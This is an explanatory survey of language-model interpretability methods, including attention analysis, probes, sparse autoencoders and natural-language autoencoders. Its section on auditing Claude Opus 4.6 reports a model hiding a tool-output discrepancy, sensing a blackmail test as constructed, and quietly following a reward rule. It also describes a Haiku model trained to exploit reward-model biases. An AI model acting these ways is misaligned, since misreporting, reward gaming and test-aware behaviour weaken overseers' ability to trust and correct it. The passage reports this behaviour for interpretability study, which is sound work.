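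The effect of a weight also depends on which inputs occur. A weight might strongly connect two features yet never matter, because the first feature never appears in a context where the second could affect the output. In *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem when approximating weight matrices with simpler ones. Matching the original weights equally well in every direction wasted effort on directions that the model's activations rarely take, so their standard method uses a sample of real activations to decide which errors matter.

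Even attention heads can be hard to read from their weights. Many models rotate queries and keys according to token position, so a head has a different query-key product for each distance between tokens. When several heads jointly perform one computation, no single head's products describe it. If a network stores many features in overlapping directions, as the superposition hypothesis holds, a single weight can also contribute to many unrelated computations.

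### Splitting the weights into parts

Parameter decomposition is meant to avoid these problems by dividing a trained network's weights into parts used on different inputs. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the current approach, and *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made it more scalable. Both methods search for simple parts that add up to the original weights, so that the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input.

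The newest version comes from Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, most of whom work at the company Goodfire or the training programme MATS. They write each weight matrix W as a sum:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each part $c$ responds to one direction in the activations, $V_c$, and writes in one direction, $U_c$. There can be more parts than the matrix has rows or columns, which allows for superposition. A second network learns to predict which parts the model needs at each token, and training penalises the decomposition if removing the others changes the model's output.

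The method removes different combinations of the parts that seem unneeded, including combinations that an optimiser has chosen to do as much damage as possible. Removing them all together isn't enough, because two parts might have large effects that cancel out. Removing both would then change nothing, even though the model was using both.

Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 parts were in use, but on average only 205 mattered at any one token. When the researchers allowed the method more parts, the number in use hardly changed, which suggests the parts are not just a product of how many were allowed.

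The decomposition also splits up the query-key product:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_{c,c'} V_{Q,c}\left(U_{Q,c}^\top U_{K,c'}\right)V_{K,c'}^\top$$

Each term pairs a query part with a key part, and the bracket measures how strongly they interact. One pair responds to "it" followed by a verb such as "is". Another directs attention to recent tokens across several heads. When the researchers removed that pair's interaction, attention to recent tokens collapsed in all the heads where it had been moderate or strong.

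These results are promising, but the parts don't fully reproduce the model. Using only the parts marked as needed, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. A long enough search could also find combinations of "unneeded" parts whose removal wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, but these shortfalls could mean that the parts miss some of the model's mechanisms.

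They also edited the model by hand, changing one part's output so that the model completed emoticons as surprised faces. Fine-tuning on 947 examples did the same thing with fewer side effects, and the researchers say they cherry-picked the task. The edit is better evidence that they understood that part than that the method is already a good way to change models.

Yan and colleagues use a less demanding method, which approximates each matrix as the product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between the two has few connections. The method needed less than 1% of the data that competing methods used for their replacements, and the team tried it on one matrix in a model with 27 billion parameters. They also replaced all the attention and feed-forward matrices in the much smaller GPT-2 Small, but this required further training to stop errors from building up. One version uses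 no data, but the others, like parameter decomposition, depend on running the model and so don't rely on the weights alone.

### Training models to be readable

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried training models whose weights would be easier to read. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, they trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had just a few connections.

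To find the circuit for a task, researchers removed as many components as they could while keeping the model accurate, fixing each removed component at its average value. Across 20 simple tasks, the circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit badly damaged performance.

One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuit for this task has 12 nodes and nine connections. An early layer produces two signals, one that detects any quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first signal as its key and the second as its value. The head's query-key product finds the opening mark, and its output-value product copies the mark's type.

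A second circuit counts how deeply lists are nested by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text. Gao and colleagues predicted that a long list would dilute the average, so the model would fail to close the outer list. The full model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure is better evidence for their account of the circuit than explaining answers they had already seen.

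Those circuits cover narrow tasks, and a weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested single weights on a broad range of text. They set a weight to zero, found where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. A weight passed if its rule reliably accounted for at least three-quarters of the weight's effect on new text, without applying to more than half of the text. About 15% of the nonzero weights passed in a model from Gao and colleagues, and about 10% in another sparse model. In two dense models, the figures were 1.5% and 0.4%. Sparse training helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no short rule that passes.

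Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as dense models of the same ability. At a fixed size, making a model sparser makes its circuits smaller but its predictions worse. Larger models improve this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping them readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They don't expect the method to produce a frontier model or fully explain an existing one.

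The researchers also tried training a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change into the dense model's activations, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quote. A similar test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect.

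## What attention patterns show and leave out

Attention patterns are the easiest part of a transformer to read, because a program can display each one as shading over the words of the prompt. But the arithmetic of attention means that a head can give most of its attention to the word "waste" in a film review even if that word isn't why the model classified the review as negative.

### A three-token pattern

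Take the prompt "The dog barked", with one token per word. With softmax written out, the proportion that a head draws from position j when it updates position i is

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp\left(q_i^\top k_j / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp\left(q_i^\top k_m / \sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}\right)}$$

where $q_i$ is the query at i and $k_j$ is the key at j. Suppose queries and keys have four entries, so the divisor is 2. Let the query at "barked" be (2, 0, 2, 0), and let the keys be (1, 0, 1, 0) for "The", (0, 1, 0, 1) for "dog" and (1, 0, 0, 0) for "barked". Multiplying the query by each key gives 4, 0 and 2, and halving these gives scores of 2, 0 and 1. Their exponentials are 7.39, 1 and 2.72, which add up to 11.11. Dividing each by the total gives the bottom row of the pattern. If the query at "dog" is (0, 2, 0, 0), the same steps give the middle row.

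| Position being updated | Share from "The" | Share from "dog" | Share from "barked" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "dog" | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0 |
| "barked" | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Attention weights depend only on the differences between scores. Scores of 102, 100 and 101 would give the same bottom row, so 0.67 means that "The" scored higher than the other two words, but it doesn't show that "The" was a good match.

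Suppose the vectors the head copies, after multiplication by its output matrix, have lengths of 0.5 for "The", 8 for "dog" and 2 for "barked". Multiplying these by the shares in the bottom row gives contributions with lengths of about 0.33, 0.72 and 0.49, so "dog" contributes the most even though it has the smallest share of attention.

A large contribution from a head may still have no effect on the answer. Later components may not use the direction the head writes in, or another head may cancel its output by writing the opposite vector. The pattern also refers to positions, although people tend to read it as referring to words. By the middle layers, earlier heads have added information about "dog" to the vector at "barked", so a head that attends to "barked" may be copying information about the dog.

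### Attention sinks

Transformers give the first token a disproportionate share of their attention, even when it means little or only marks the start of the text. Researchers call such a position an attention sink. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) measures the effect by counting the heads that give the first token at least 30% of their attention.

A head that attends to a sink copies little from it. *Geometric Analysis of Token Selection in Multi-Head Attention* (2026) found that the value vector at the sink was three to ten times shorter than a typical one in the same head. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) explains the consequence with an upper limit on the length of the head's mixture of value vectors:

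$$\left\lVert \sum_j A_{ij} v_j \right\rVert \le \sum_j A_{ij} \lVert v_j \rVert$$

If a sink with a value vector of length 0.1 takes 90% of the attention, and the other value vectors have length 1, the mixture has a length of at most 0.19. The head therefore leaves the residual stream almost unchanged. Without a sink, the head could not easily do this, because its attention proportions have to sum to one even when nothing in the prompt is relevant.

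But a sink can affect the output just by taking attention away from other positions. If we removed "The" from the calculation for "barked", the share for "dog" would rise from 0.09 to 0.27, tripling its contribution. The vector copied from the sink may matter too. *BOS Summary* (2026) cites an analysis arguing that sinks encode structured, global information that shapes the output.

The sink's position seems to come from the structure of attention rather than the meaning of the first word. The first token can attend only to itself, so a head copies its value vector without averaging, whereas later positions receive averages of several vectors, which vary less. *The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (2026) ran sequences of random tokens through a model and found much higher variance at the first position than at later ones. According to *What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026), a sink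 forms there within two layers even without a start marker. The paper also cites experiments that created a sink at a token in the middle of a text, either by stopping it from attending to earlier tokens or by raising the variance of its attention output. Making the token's vector longer did not create a sink.

### Induction heads

Induction heads help a model continue a sequence that it has already seen in the prompt. Suppose the prompt is K R M T K R M, where the letters stand for random tokens. The next token should be T, and since the tokens are random, the model can't get this from grammar or general knowledge. An induction head produces the following pattern in the second half of the prompt:

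| Token being updated | Where the head mostly attends | Token it makes more likely next |
|---|---|---|
| Second K | R, just after the first K | R |
| Second R | M, just after the first R | M |
| Second M | T, just after the first M | T |

On the full grid, this appears as a diagonal stripe three positions behind the current token.

The letters K and R have nothing in common to match, so the induction head depends on another head in an earlier layer, which attends from each token to the one before it. At the first R, this previous-token head copies in information about K, so the vector there represents both R and the token before it. In a later layer, the induction head's query at the second K matches keys that represent "the preceding token was K", so the head attends to R and copies it into the prediction. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*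 (2024) calls these two steps prefix matching and copying. The stripe shows where the induction head attends, but not that it attends there because of information the previous-token head copied.

Researchers then tested whether models use these heads. *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that when Olsson and colleagues ablated induction heads, models lost most of their in-context learning, the ability to use earlier parts of a prompt to predict later ones. Induction heads also appear abruptly early in training, around the time of a sudden change in the model's loss. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) studies this coincidence. Timing alone is weak evidence, since something else could cause both changes. Olsson and colleagues therefore altered the architecture to change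 when the heads could form, and the timing of the improvement in in-context learning shifted to match.

A model can also learn to repeat sequences without the usual stripe. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2025), researchers penalised models during training for prefix matching. Under two settings of the penalty, the models showed less of the pattern but still learned to repeat random sequences, by reading the information from neighbouring positions. Ablation can show that a trained model relies on its induction heads, but another model could do the same task with a different attention pattern. A missing stripe is therefore poor evidence that a model can't continue a repeated sequence.

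### The 2019 dispute over attention as explanation

Before transformers became standard, many language systems were recurrent networks, which process a text word by word, with a single attention step added. Papers often displayed the attention weights as a heat map and presented the map as an explanation of the system's answer.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested two things that should be true if the heat maps were faithful explanations. Attention weights should agree with other measures of each word's importance, and very different weights should lead to different predictions. Neither was consistently true. For the first test, they compared attention weights with a gradient measure, which estimates how much a small change to each word would alter the output. On IMDb film reviews, the average rank correlation between the two was only 0.37 for a recurrent network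 and about 0.65 for a simpler model that processed each word separately. They suspected that the difference arose because a recurrent network's vector for one word can contain information about all the others.

The second test changed the attention weights and kept the rest of the network fixed. In one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste". An alternative set emphasised "was", but the network still gave a score of 0.01, which is strongly negative. Shuffling the weights at random changed the score by a median of 0.006. Many other texts had similar alternatives. The main exception was hospital notes for patients with diabetes, perhaps because a few words in those notes determine the answer.

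Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the second test. Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, so they hadn't shown that any trained model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether the tasks needed attention. On one news dataset, replacing the learned weights with equal ones lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy with a maximum of 1, only from 0.964 to 0.960. Finding alternative weights is unsurprising if attention makes no difference to a task. They also retrained the network from eight random starting points to see how much attention normally varies. It varied a lot for hospital notes without a diabetes diagnosis, which made Jain and Wallace's alternatives less impressive.

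Next, they trained complete models to imitate the original predictions while using different attention weights. This worked, though the weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had. On IMDb, one such model got an F1 score of 0.906, compared with 0.902 for the original.

Finally, they took attention weights from different sources and used them in a simple model that processed each word without its context. The F1 scores were:

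| Source of the weights | Diabetes notes | Anaemia notes | Short film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple model itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original recurrent network | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Network trained to attend differently | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original attention weights helped the simple model on every dataset, while the alternative weights mostly did not. The original weights therefore contain information about which words matter, but weights can be useful to a second model without showing what the first one relied on.

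The two papers are more compatible than their titles suggest. Jain and Wallace showed that a heat map can't establish that the highlighted words produced the prediction, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that learned attention is not arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter also distinguished plausible explanations, which people find convincing, from faithful ones, which match the model's computation. Only faithfulness matters for process-level evidence, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their results should worry anyone who wants a single faithful explanation from attention.

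Both papers tested small recurrent networks, mostly on classification. A large transformer has hundreds or thousands of heads, so no single heat map could explain its answer. Researchers now more often ask what a particular head contributes and why it attends where it does. *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second question with a prompt about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with a second "Aunt". Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". Anthropic's earlier attribution graphs, which estimate how features on a prompt contribute to the answer, traced this back to the "Sally" in the prompt but didn't show why the model attended to that token instead of another.

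### Breaking an attention score into features

An attention score depends on two residual vectors, so if researchers can write each vector as a sum of features, they can write the score as a sum over pairs of features. Suppose the vector at position i is roughly $\sum_m a_m f_m$ and the vector at j is roughly $\sum_n b_n f_n$, where each f is a feature's direction and a and b measure how active the features are. Before scaling, the score is then

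$$s_{ij} \approx \sum_{m,n} a_m b_n\, f_m^\top W_{QK} f_n$$

*What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) gives a similar formula. Each term is the amount by which a pair of features, one on the query side and one on the key side, raises or lowers the attention score. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few features. Extra terms cover constants and the part of the activations that the autoencoder doesn't reproduce.

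This method shows that the model completes the Aunt Sally prompt with a version of the induction mechanism that relies on meaning. The earlier heads move information from "Aunt" to "Sally" mainly because a "first name" feature on the query side interacts with a "title before a name" feature on the key side. The later heads attend more strongly to names, and still more strongly to names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues selected between 3 and 10% of the model's heads and removed the "name of an aunt or uncle" feature from "Sally" only where it affected those heads' attention. The model then predicted common aunts' names instead of "Sally".

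When the researchers in this experiment kept the attention patterns of all the other heads fixed, they needed to change fewer than half as many heads to get the same effect. They suspect that later heads normally start attending when earlier ones stop, which is known as the hydra effect. Ablating a single head may therefore make it look less important than it was.

In another case, Haiku had to say whether a banana is yellow. One group of heads attended from the colour to "banana" when the two matched, and another group did so when they clashed. Weakening a "yellow" feature and adding a "red" one on the query side shifted attention from the first group to the second and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No". The same heads helped the model check whether 18+5=23. In that check, a feature for numbers separated by intervals of 5 interacted with the "5" in the sum. Kamath and colleagues found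 no clear evidence that the model first calculated 23 and then compared it with the stated answer. A model may therefore use different processes to add and to check a sum.

Breaking down one attention score doesn't fully explain the attention pattern, because each token's share of attention also depends on the scores at other positions. Franco and Crovella (2025), in *Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models*, therefore measure how much a head prefers one token to the average of the others. They then look for the smallest set of earlier components, and of directions those components write in, whose removal would stop the head from attending to that token.

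*Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) describes two more difficulties. The number of possible pairs grows with the square of the number of features, and the features that attract attention may not be the ones the head copies. In the induction example, the head attends to R's position because K came just before it, but the information it copies is R.

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, use a method that doesn't need an autoencoder. They choose a property, such as being a fruit, and collect queries along with keys that match on the property and keys that don't. They then compute

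$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}\left[q k_{+}^\top\right] - \mathbb{E}\left[q k_{-}^\top\right]$$

where $k_+$ is a matching key, $k_-$ is a non-matching key, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. If the examples are otherwise alike, the subtraction leaves only the interaction due to the chosen property. A standard matrix decomposition then gives the directions in the queries and keys that carry it.

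The method recovered the relevant directions in a small artificial task where the researchers knew the right answer. Swapping the keys' components along those directions moved all the attention to the chosen token. The method became unreliable when the head had too few dimensions to keep the properties separate.

Lee and colleagues then studied Llama 3.1 8B with prompts that assigned nine objects to nine boxes and asked which box held one of them, such as the jam. Some heads found the box partly by the object's identity and partly by its place in the list. Swapping either component between two boxes moved some of the attention, and swapping both moved most of it. Swapping random directions instead had a negligible effect. Part of the attention score remained unexplained, and researchers have to decide in advance which properties to look for.

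### What an attention pattern can support

An attention pattern alone shows how a head divided its attention on one prompt. If a position's share is close to zero, the head copied almost nothing directly from it, unless the value vector there was very long. The same information could still have arrived through another position. A pattern that recurs across many prompts, like the stripe on repeated random tokens, is a good reason to suspect that the head has a particular function.

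To show that attention to a position affected the answer, researchers also need to know what the head copied, and to change or remove it while accounting for how other heads may compensate. To explain why the head attended there, they need to identify the features behind the attention score and show that changing them changes where the head attends. Kamath and colleagues did this for the later heads in the Aunt Sally example, but did not establish how word order affects the earlier heads. In a text that mentions several aunts and uncles, those earlier heads would have to match each name with the right title.

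## Reading activations

To find out what an attention head has copied, researchers have to read the activations. They can use a probe to answer one question about an activation vector, the logit lens to get a ranking of words from it, a sparse autoencoder to get a list of features, and a natural-language autoencoder to get a few short paragraphs of English.

### Probes and control tasks

To build a probe, researchers run a model on many inputs and save one activation vector h from each. They label every vector with the property they are looking for, such as whether the first number in a sum is odd, and train a much smaller model to predict the labels. A linear probe calculates

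$$p = \sigma(w^\top h + b)$$

where p is the estimated probability that the property is present, w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. If h is (2, 1, 3), w is (1.5, −1, 0) and b is −0.5, then the sum is 1.5 and p is 0.82. The weights pick out a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far h points along it.

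According to Barez and colleagues, probing flourished between 2016 and 2019, when researchers tested whether a layer's activations contained information about syntactic categories, semantic roles or sentence length. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) limited each probe to k neurons. A probe with k = 1 tests whether a single neuron is enough to predict a property, and increasing k shows how widely the model spreads that property across neurons.

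Because a probe is trained on labels, it can learn the answers from them instead of finding them in the model. Suppose the prompt starts with the first number, which ranges from 0 to 99. Each number then always produces the same vector, so there are only 100 distinct vectors. If these are linearly independent, as 100 vectors in 4,096 dimensions usually are, some linear probe will fit any set of labels. A probe for odd numbers could score 100% on these vectors even if the model represented nothing about oddness.

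A control task measures how much a probe can memorise. Researchers keep the same vectors but randomly assign each number a label that it keeps wherever it occurs, such as "yes" for 36 and 37 and "no" for 38. The model can't represent these labels, because the researchers made them up, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In this example both are 100%, so selectivity is zero and the probe's success is not evidence that the model represents the real labels.

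Testing the probe on numbers it wasn't trained on would solve that problem, but it is harder to avoid with words, because common words appear in both the training and the test sentences. In an invented example, a large probe with several layers predicts parts of speech with 97% accuracy and random labels with 93%, while a linear probe scores 96% and 70%. The linear probe is slightly less accurate on parts of speech, but it provides much better evidence that the activations distinguish them.

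High selectivity makes it unlikely that a probe succeeds by memorisation, but the probe may still have learned something that usually accompanies the intended property. For example, a probe for true statements might instead detect statements that people often make. Probes can also do well on networks with random weights, and a model may never use the information that a probe finds.

### The logit lens

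The logit lens needs no labels or training. Its input is a residual vector from an intermediate layer, and it treats that vector as if it had come from the last one:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(h_\ell)$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the vector after layer ℓ, Norm is the rescaling the model applies before its output, and $W_U$ is its final weight matrix. The result is the score, or logit, that the model would give each token in the vocabulary if the remaining layers added nothing.

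In a toy model with a two-entry residual stream, a two-token vocabulary and no rescaling, the rows of $W_U$ are (1, 0) for "95" and (0.8, 0.6) for "94". If the vector at "=" in "36+59=" is (1, 2) halfway through the model, "95" scores 1 and "94" scores 2. If it is (5, −1) at the end, "95" scores 5 and "94" scores 3.4. These scores alone don't show that the model first estimated the sum and then corrected it.

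That conclusion may be wrong, because nothing in training requires a middle layer to represent things in the same directions as the output. The vector (1, 2) might represent a carried digit that later layers use, and only happen to resemble the output vector for "94". The tuned lens tries to deal with this by learning a correction for each layer:

$$\text{scores}_\ell = W_U\,\mathrm{Norm}(A_\ell h_\ell + c_\ell)$$

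Training chooses the matrix $A_\ell$ and the vector $c_\ell$ so that the result comes close to the model's final prediction. As with probes, the learned correction may compute something that researchers then attribute to the model. The Jacobian lens, a newer related method, instead uses estimates of how an activation affects later ones. The logit lens and the tuned lens also describe every activation as a ranking of tokens, but many things a model might represent, such as "there is a digit to carry", have no token of their own.

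### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects only the property it was built to detect. Researchers would like to discover what a model represents without guessing it first, and the superposition hypothesis suggests why this is difficult.

A two-dimensional space can hold only two perpendicular directions, but three fit if they don't have to be perpendicular. For example, $f_1 = (0, 1)$, $f_2 = (0.87, -0.5)$ and $f_3 = (-0.87, -0.5)$ are 120 degrees apart. If only the second feature is active, at strength 2, the activation is (1.73, −1). Its dot products with the three directions are −1, 2 and −1, so only the second feature gets a positive reading. If all three features are equally active, the vectors cancel and the information is lost. The arrangement works well only when few features are active at once, which is plausible for text, since most passages mention very few of the things a model can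 represent.

The drawback is that neither number has a simple meaning. The second is positive for the first feature and negative for the other two. A neuron like this, which responds to several apparently unrelated things, is called polysemantic.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) tries to recover the features from the overlapping directions. Its encoder turns an activation h into a longer list of feature strengths z, and its decoder turns the list back into an approximation of h:

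$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h + b_e), \qquad \hat{h} = W_d z + b_d$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training adjusts the matrices and constants to minimise the average of

$$\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

The first term penalises inaccurate reconstruction, and the second penalises feature strengths, which keeps most of them at zero. The number λ sets the balance between the two. Many newer SAEs limit the number of active features in other ways.

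Suppose training has found the right three directions, the encoder and decoder both use them, and the constants are zero. The table shows what happens to two activations when λ is 0.1.

| Features in the model | Activation h | SAE's feature strengths z | Reconstruction | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second at strength 2 | (1.73, −1) | (0, 2, 0) | (1.73, −1) | 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| First at strength 1, second at strength 2 | (1.73, 0) | (0, 1.5, 0) | (1.30, −0.75) | 0.75 + 0.15 = 0.9 |

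In the second case, the SAE misses the first feature and underestimates the second, even though it has learned all the right directions. The correct strengths, (1, 2, 0), would give a loss of only 0.3, but this encoder can't produce them because the overlap between the two features cancels the reading for the first.

An SAE's features come without labels. Researchers usually read the passages that activate a feature most strongly, or have a language model read them, and write a label that seems to fit. Labeling is another step where interpretation can go wrong. Barez and colleagues list feature splitting, feature absorption and instability among the known problems with the features themselves.

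Feature splitting happens because researchers choose how many features a sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns. A small SAE might have one feature for numbers, and a larger one might have separate features for years, prices and telephone numbers. Both can reconstruct the activations reasonably well, so researchers can't use an SAE to determine how many features the model itself uses.

In feature absorption, a specific feature replaces a general one on some inputs. Suppose the model represents "begins with s" in one direction and "is the word *short*" in a perpendicular direction, each at strength 1. An SAE with a separate feature for each would incur a sparsity penalty of 2λ whenever "short" appeared. A single feature pointing halfway between the two directions could reconstruct the activation equally well at strength 1.41, for a penalty of 1.41λ. Training therefore favours a "short" feature that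 includes the first letter, while the "begins with s" feature stays at zero for that word. Anyone who used the general feature to find words beginning with s would miss "short".

SAEs are also unstable. When two are trained on the same activations from different random starting points, some features in one will have no close match in the other. A feature that appears in only one of several runs is weak evidence about how the model divides up its inputs, although it may still be useful for predicting or changing what the model does.

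### Natural-language autoencoders

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced the list of features with ordinary text. Their natural-language autoencoder (NLA), developed at Anthropic, consists of two language models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a prompt in which the activation takes the place of one token's vector, and writes a description of fewer than 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only the description and has to produce the original activation:

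$$h \;\rightarrow\; \text{description} \;\rightarrow\; \hat{h}$$

Training rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that let the reconstructor closely reproduce h, and simultaneously trains the reconstructor to reproduce h more closely. The team measures success by the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor does no better than always outputting the average activation and 1 if every reconstruction is exact.

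The verbaliser writes nonsense without some preparation, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first trained it on summaries of the text leading up to each activation. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write the summaries by asking it what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" at that point. This initial training alone gave a score of 0.3 to 0.4, and the main training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

The team tested NLAs for three Claude models on five tasks where the team knew something the activation ought to contain. Results improved during training on every task, though sometimes only a little. On a classification task, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86%. The tasks are useful for comparing NLAs, but a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five, so they don't show that an NLA finds anything a reader of the text would miss.

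### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic also used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian even before the prompt mentioned vodka, the most obvious clue. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language, and later found such examples in the training data.

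In another case, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool they had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this, because features for answers ending in 91 were already active while the model read the problem. The descriptions mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

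They also looked for evaluation awareness, in which a model represents its situation as a test. One test gives the model an opportunity to blackmail an engineer who plans to replace it. Opus 4.6 didn't blackmail him or say that it suspected a test, but the NLA's description of the model's activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure this more widely, the team took 50 tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware of being tested if the description of at least one token referred to a test. The model counted as aware in 4% of transcripts from real use of Claude Code, a programming tool. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never said that it was being tested. Making the prompts of 11 evaluations more realistic lowered the rate or left it the same on each, though several of the differences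 could be noise.

These results are good evidence that the descriptions respond to whatever makes a prompt look like a test. But the grader counted it as evaluation awareness when a remark said the format was consistent with SWE-bench, a well-known programming benchmark. A model could recognise a benchmark's format without representing anything about being watched or graded. The measure also missed cases on the blackmail evaluation, where it found awareness less often than the model openly expressed it.

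### Does accurate reconstruction make a description true?

A description can help the reconstructor without being true. At worst, the two models could develop a private code in which words don't have their usual meanings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so the useful information seems to be mostly in the ordinary meaning of the text.

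The NLA's descriptions are often wrong in their details. Given a passage about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific source that the passage didn't mention. The false name probably still helps the reconstructor, because it belongs to the right subject. On average, deleting true statements from the descriptions damaged the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false statements on the right subject damaged it more than deleting unrelated ones. False statements were about as common at the end of the main training as at the beginning, even though reconstruction had improved a great deal.

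The researchers therefore trust general themes more than details, and trust a claim more if it recurs across several tokens. They established both rules with claims about the input text, which anyone can check. It is unknown whether the rules also work for claims about what the model intends or suspects.

The verbaliser could also add things that aren't in the activation. It is a full language model, so it can infer plausible details from a few clues, and it learned its style from summaries that described what a model must be thinking. For both reasons, thought-like phrases in its output are weak evidence that the model being read had those thoughts.

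Another of the team's experiments has the same difficulty. They asked AI agents to find out what was wrong with a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that other researchers had trained to exploit biases in the system that scored its answers. The model had learned about these biases from documents describing an invented Oxford study. Agents with an NLA found the underlying cause without seeing the training data, which SAEs did not reliably help them do. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained knowledge of the fake study. When a description mentioned the study, the activation might have contained that information, or it might have contained something vaguer that led the verbaliser to supply the study from its own weights. The difference may not matter to an auditor, but it matters for a claim about what the model represented at that moment.

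The team got more direct evidence by intervening on the model's activations. They gave Opus 4.6 a reward rule that favoured even numbers and asked it for an odd number, and it usually gave an even one without mentioning the reward. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description, had the reconstructor turn both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at one token. The model gave odd numbers much more often. The edit didn't involve any particular number, so it probably changed something about how the model represented the rule. The original behaviour was fragile, though, and the researchers couldn't reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

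NLAs are most useful for suggesting hypotheses to test by other means, as they did for the training examples with mismatched languages. They also need about 500 tokens to describe each activation, so the team finds it impractical to describe every token in a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### The dispute over neurons

Superposition gave researchers a reason to stop studying neurons individually. If a network puts unrelated features in the same neuron because they rarely occur together, the combination is not evidence of how the network computes, and researchers have to separate the features first. Early attempts to interpret neurons seemed to confirm this. In 2023, Anthropic researchers scored the median neuron in a small one-layer model 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable in the model it studied.

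Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project, now thinks this evidence was misleading. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay Goodfire published in October 2026, he argues that most neurons have one main job and that researchers can study them directly. He calls this a working hypothesis.

Cammarata's first evidence comes from image networks. One neuron in InceptionV1 responds to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, and he now thinks it detects V shapes. It also responds to foxes' faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*. Almost none of the neurons in InceptionV1's last layer were easy to interpret, but when Cammarata added newer architectural improvements and retrained the network at the same size on the same data, 99 to 100% of them were.

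He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. If the superposition hypothesis is right, a network with too few neurons should pack unrelated features together. Instead, the smaller networks had broader neurons. For example, a smaller network had one neuron for cars in general, while a larger network had several for different kinds of car. This is his best evidence against superposition in these networks, although it comes from image models.

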